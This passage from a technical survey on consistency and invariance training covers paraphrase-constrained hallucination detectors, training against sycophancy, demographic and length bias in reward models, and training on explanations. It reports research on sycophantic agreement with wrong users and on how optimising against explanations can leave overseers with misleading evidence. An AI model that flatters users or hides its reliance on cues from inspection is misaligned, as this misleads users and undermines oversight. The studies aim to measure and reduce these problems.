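In *Constrained Paraphrase Consistency for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Lin, Hong and colleagues (2026) directly limit the difference between outputs. Their detector estimates the probability that a document supports a claim. A paraphrase shouldn't change this estimate, so they paraphrase the training texts by translating them into French and back, then compare the predictions for the original and the paraphrase.

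Let $y$ be the correct label, $\hat y$ the prediction on the original text and $\hat y_p$ the prediction on the paraphrase. Training minimises the ordinary loss on the original texts subject to

$$J(\hat y, \hat y_p) \le \varepsilon_1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathrm{CE}(y, \hat y_p) \le \varepsilon_2.$$

$J$ is the Jeffreys divergence, the average of the KL divergences in the two directions. For two probabilities $p$ and $q$ it equals $\tfrac12(p-q)$ times the difference between their log-odds, so predictions of 0.9 and 0.7 give 0.135. The second constraint limits the cross-entropy loss on the paraphrase, which prevents the detector from being consistently wrong.

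Each constraint has one multiplier for the whole dataset, which the primal-dual loop updates at every step:

$$\lambda_1 \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda_1 + 0.001\,(J - \varepsilon_1)\big), \qquad \lambda_2 \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda_2 + 0.001\,(\mathrm{CE} - \varepsilon_2)\big).$$

Lin and colleagues set both tolerances to zero, so the multipliers can rise but never fall, as with the zero budgets discussed earlier. The paper, however, describes them as adapting in both directions. The multipliers also rise slowly. With a constant divergence of 0.135, the first rises by only 0.135 in 1,000 steps, so its random starting value may matter as much as the updates.

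The evaluation covers 11 datasets and uses the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged items that were flagged correctly with the share of items needing a flag that the detector caught. The comparison with FactCG, an earlier detector, uses the same two underlying language models.

| Detector | Average F1, DeBERTa | Average F1, Flan-T5 |
|---|---|---|
| FactCG | 77.14 | 78.47 |
| Both constraints, learned multipliers | 79.73 | 79.11 |
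| Consistency constraint only | 78.43 | not reported |
| Label constraint only | 77.38 | not reported |
| Both constraints, fixed weights | 77.29 | not reported |

Learned multipliers scored 2.4 points higher than fixed weights, but Lin and colleagues report only one fixed setting, so better-chosen fixed weights might do as well. About 95% of the total gain over FactCG with DeBERTa comes from three of the 11 datasets. Using Spanish instead of French as the translation language lowers the average to 78.36, slightly below FactCG with Flan-T5. Limiting the distance between the model's internal representations of the two texts, instead of between its predictions, gave lower averages in all three languages tested.

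The largest gap in the evidence is that the results include accuracy but not how often a paraphrase changes the prediction, which the constraint is supposed to limit. The experiment shows that a constrained objective can be practical for text and may improve accuracy, but not that the detector stayed within a sensitivity budget.

### A user's stated opinion

A paraphrase changes the wording of a whole text. Other work targets one specific cue, most often a user's opinion, because language models tend to be sycophantic, meaning they agree with users even when the users are wrong.

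In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) use two training methods that pair each question with a copy in which the user favours a wrong answer. Bias-augmented consistency training records the model's answer to the plain question, then trains the model to give that answer to the copy. Activation consistency training penalises the squared distance between the model's internal activations on the two prompts, over the final stretch of text that they share. Both methods penalise a difference between the two prompts in a pair, with a fixed weight of 1 for outputs and 0.0001 for activations, rather than an input gradient.

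The first number in each cell is the percentage of questions on which the model avoided the user's wrong suggestion. The second is its accuracy on the same kind of exam questions without a suggestion.

| Model | Before | Matching outputs | Matching activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 / 61.0 | 61.7 / 61.6 | 64.0 / 58.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 / 81.4 | 79.5 / 82.3 | 80.1 / 83.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 / 90.3 | 89.2 / 89.1 | 86.7 / 87.8 |

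The gains are large for the two Gemma models and small for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had less room to improve. The two methods also changed Gemma 3 4B differently. Training on outputs moved its activations for the two prompts further apart, so similar behaviour doesn't require similar internal processing.

These tests used only wrong suggestions. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) also tested correct ones in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*. They trained Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B with four methods that all rely on paired prompts: the two above, one that matches attention patterns, and one that uses reinforcement learning to equalise how often the model gives the suggested answer with and without the cue.

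On questions that the models got wrong without help, correct suggestions lost about as much influence as wrong ones. The drop for correct suggestions minus the drop for wrong ones ranged from −2 to +7 percentage points across the methods. We should expect this because ignoring the cue minimises all of these objectives. A sensitivity budget has the same drawback, since it limits the dependence on a user's hint whether or not the hint is right, just as a penalty on sensitivity to asthma weakens a dependence that should change sign.

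The effect also depended on where the cue appeared. During training, it always came before the question. When Gupta and colleagues compared cues that had originally been about equally persuasive, activation matching on Llama removed 82% of harmful cue-following if the cue came before the answer options and 17% if it came after. On Llama, the reinforcement-learning method depended much less on position. Still, a model that meets a budget for one wording and position may exceed it with a different wording or position.

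### Demographic cues and reward models

Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning against a reward model, a network that scores answers. If the reward model responds to an irrelevant cue, the language model learns to respond to it too. Demir, Shen and colleagues found in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) that a widely available reward model scored identical answers higher when the prompt mentioned a white or male person than when it mentioned a black or female one. Ordinary reinforcement learning then increased the differences in how a 4-billion-parameter language model treated the groups.

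Their training uses pairs of prompts that differ only in race or gender. The simplest of their four objectives penalises differences between the next-word probabilities for the two prompts. This worked well on multiple-choice tests, but in longer answers the model inserted short demographic phrases and the two answers diverged. This objective also penalises harmless differences, such as a change of pronoun.

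An alternative is to penalise half the squared difference between the average rewards for the two prompts, $\tfrac12(\mu - \mu')^2$. However, reward models learn only to rank answers to the same prompt, so their scores for different prompts may not be on the same scale. If a reward model adds 2 points to every answer about a man, for example, equally good answers about a man and a woman will differ by 2 points. Demir and colleagues avoid this by swapping the demographic words in the answer about the woman and scoring it under the man's prompt, so that both answers get the extra 2 points and the gap disappears.

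This version scored best on open-ended answers, and its rewards on other prompts were similar to those from ordinary training. But none of the objectives kept the model as even-handed as it had been before reinforcement learning. The objectives that add a penalty all give it a fixed weight of 0.1, so none of them enforces a budget.

Demir and colleagues also labelled pairs by whether demographic information should matter to the answer. Applying the objectives only to pairs where it should not matter preserved the quality of answers to the other pairs. This kind of selectivity is easier to learn than the kind Gupta and colleagues looked for, because whether a person's sex is relevant is often clear from the request, while telling a correct hint from a wrong one requires some idea of the answer.

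Several other papers deal with the length or style of an answer, and they limit quite different things:

- *DynaCF* (2026) uses a paired difference. It rewrites the preferred answer with neutral formatting, length or tone, and measures how much its lead over the rejected answer changes. The rejected answer's score cancels, so this equals the difference between the reward model's scores for the two versions.
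- *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) defines invariance as an equal reward whatever the length, all else equal. According to Demir and colleagues, its method penalises statistical dependence between the reward model's internal representations and the irrelevant attribute. It therefore uses a penalty, but not on a gradient or on the difference within a pair.
- *BaseReward* (2025) applies a fixed correction, adjusting the reward by the logarithm of the answer's length. This brought no improvement.
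- *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) reports that adding a fixed length penalty to the reward lowered performance on the task at every weight tested. Such a penalty makes answers shorter, but it doesn't make the reward model less sensitive to length.

The closest work to constraining a reward model's sensitivity is a 2026 paper by Choi and colleagues. According to Demir and colleagues, Choi's team trained reward models under fairness constraints, including counterfactual fairness.

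### What a developer has to supply

A developer needs a budget, a list of cues, and pairs of texts that differ only in the cue. The list is the hardest to get right, because these methods don't protect against a cue that nobody thought of. Gupta and colleagues' results suggest that the list should cover the positions and wordings of cues as well as their types, and include some cases in which the cue is correct.

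Pairs are easy to make for a stated opinion because a program can insert or remove it. Pairs that differ only in length are harder to make and may not exist, since a longer answer usually contains more information. The model's behaviour without the cue is also a poor training target if it answers badly. Irpan and colleagues note that people still have to choose the prompts, design the cues and filter out cases where the model's original behaviour was bad.

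As with the hospital tag, the budget can be set from the largest acceptable change in the output. For a multiple-choice question, a user's opinion could be allowed to raise the probability of the suggested answer by at most 0.02. For a reward model, a reward difference of $\Delta r$ between two answers corresponds to a preference probability of $1/(1+e^{-\Delta r})$, so a budget of 0.1 lets a cue raise that probability from 50% to about 52.5%.

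An average budget can hide a few large failures. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, instead limit the share of examples on which the loss rises by more than a threshold. They apply this to safety training rather than to cues, but the same rule could require that at most 5% of pairs differ by more than 0.1. The share itself can't guide gradient descent because it changes in jumps, so they replace it with a smoother upper bound. With their main settings, the constraint is

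$$\frac1n\sum_i\max\big(1 + 10(\Delta_i - 0.1),\ 0\big) \le 0.05,$$

where $\Delta_i$ is the rise in loss on example $i$. The left-hand side simplifies to ten times the average of $\max(\Delta_i, 0)$, so this is still a limit on an average, of 0.005, except that improvements on some examples can't offset failures on others. It does guarantee the 5% limit on the examples it covers, but it is much stricter than necessary. A rise of 0.006 on every example would violate it even though no example comes near the threshold.

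### Training on explanations

An input gradient is also a simple explanation of a model's output, because it shows which inputs affect the output when they change slightly. Penalizing the gradient trains the model on its own explanation. In a paper roundup on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, Quintin Pope argues that training on explanations is worth studying as a way to supervise models.

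Many proposals for making AI systems safe have people use interpretability tools, which show how a model works internally, to steer its training. These proposals usually imagine tools that can trace a model's internal computations, but Pope thinks existing tools of that kind cannot supervise a full training run. Maps of important inputs can already be used to supervise one. He expects many researchers to consider these maps inadequate for supervising an AI, but he thinks experiments with them can still show how to measure what supervision changed and how people can best use such tools. Future tools will probably be imperfect too, so practice with imperfect ones is useful.

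He also mentions evidence that the successes may not come from what humans highlighted. In one study of models that answer questions about images, random highlights improved accuracy about as much as human ones. His best guess is that training on any highlights makes the model smoother. In another study, human highlights helped more than random ones, provided the explanation method reflected how the model made its decisions.

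The main objection is that optimising against an explanation can make it less reliable as evidence. Once training has penalised a map's weight on the hospital tag, a blank map may mean that the model no longer depends on the tag, or only that the map has changed. Friedrich and colleagues' results support this objection, since other explanation methods still highlighted the decoy patch when the input gradient no longer did. The concern is greater for oversight, where people may want to inspect a model's reasoning because they can't list in advance the situations where it would behave badly.

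Pope replies that training can also make explanations more accurate. A good map should pass certain tests. For example, disrupting the inputs it marks as unimportant should affect the output less than disrupting those it marks as important. Training the model to pass such tests rules out many errors in the map, though it can't prove that the map is right. This reply is reasonable for a map of inputs, because anyone can change the input and look at the output. It is harder to apply to an explanation of internal reasoning, for which there may be no equally direct test.

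He also suggests measuring how far a model can be optimised against an explanation method before the method fails. The test uses a task that can't be solved without certain known inputs, and training penalises the importance that the method assigns to all of them. If the method is sound, accuracy should collapse, so high accuracy means the method has missed the model's dependence on those inputs. The input gradient at the training points can fail this test, since the step function described earlier has zero gradient there and still fits every label.

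Another reply is to keep some evidence out of training and use it to check the model. Gupta and colleagues examined a small set of attention heads that earlier work had identified as carrying cues to the answer. None of the four training methods singled out these heads. After training, resetting them to their values without the cue corrected 60 to 91% of the remaining cue-induced errors, while resetting random heads corrected at most 12%. The models followed the cue less often but still used the mechanism that carried it, which the training loss alone would not have shown. Such a check stays useful only while developers don't train on it or repeatedly use its results to choose between models.

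Limiting how much a model's outputs differ between paired inputs avoids part of the objection because it constrains the model's behaviour rather than an explanation of that behaviour. If swapping the cue no longer changes the answer, the model is insensitive to that swap. But once the model has been trained on these pairs, its results on them are no longer reliable evidence about other cases, so the useful evidence comes from cues, wordings and positions that the developer kept out of training.
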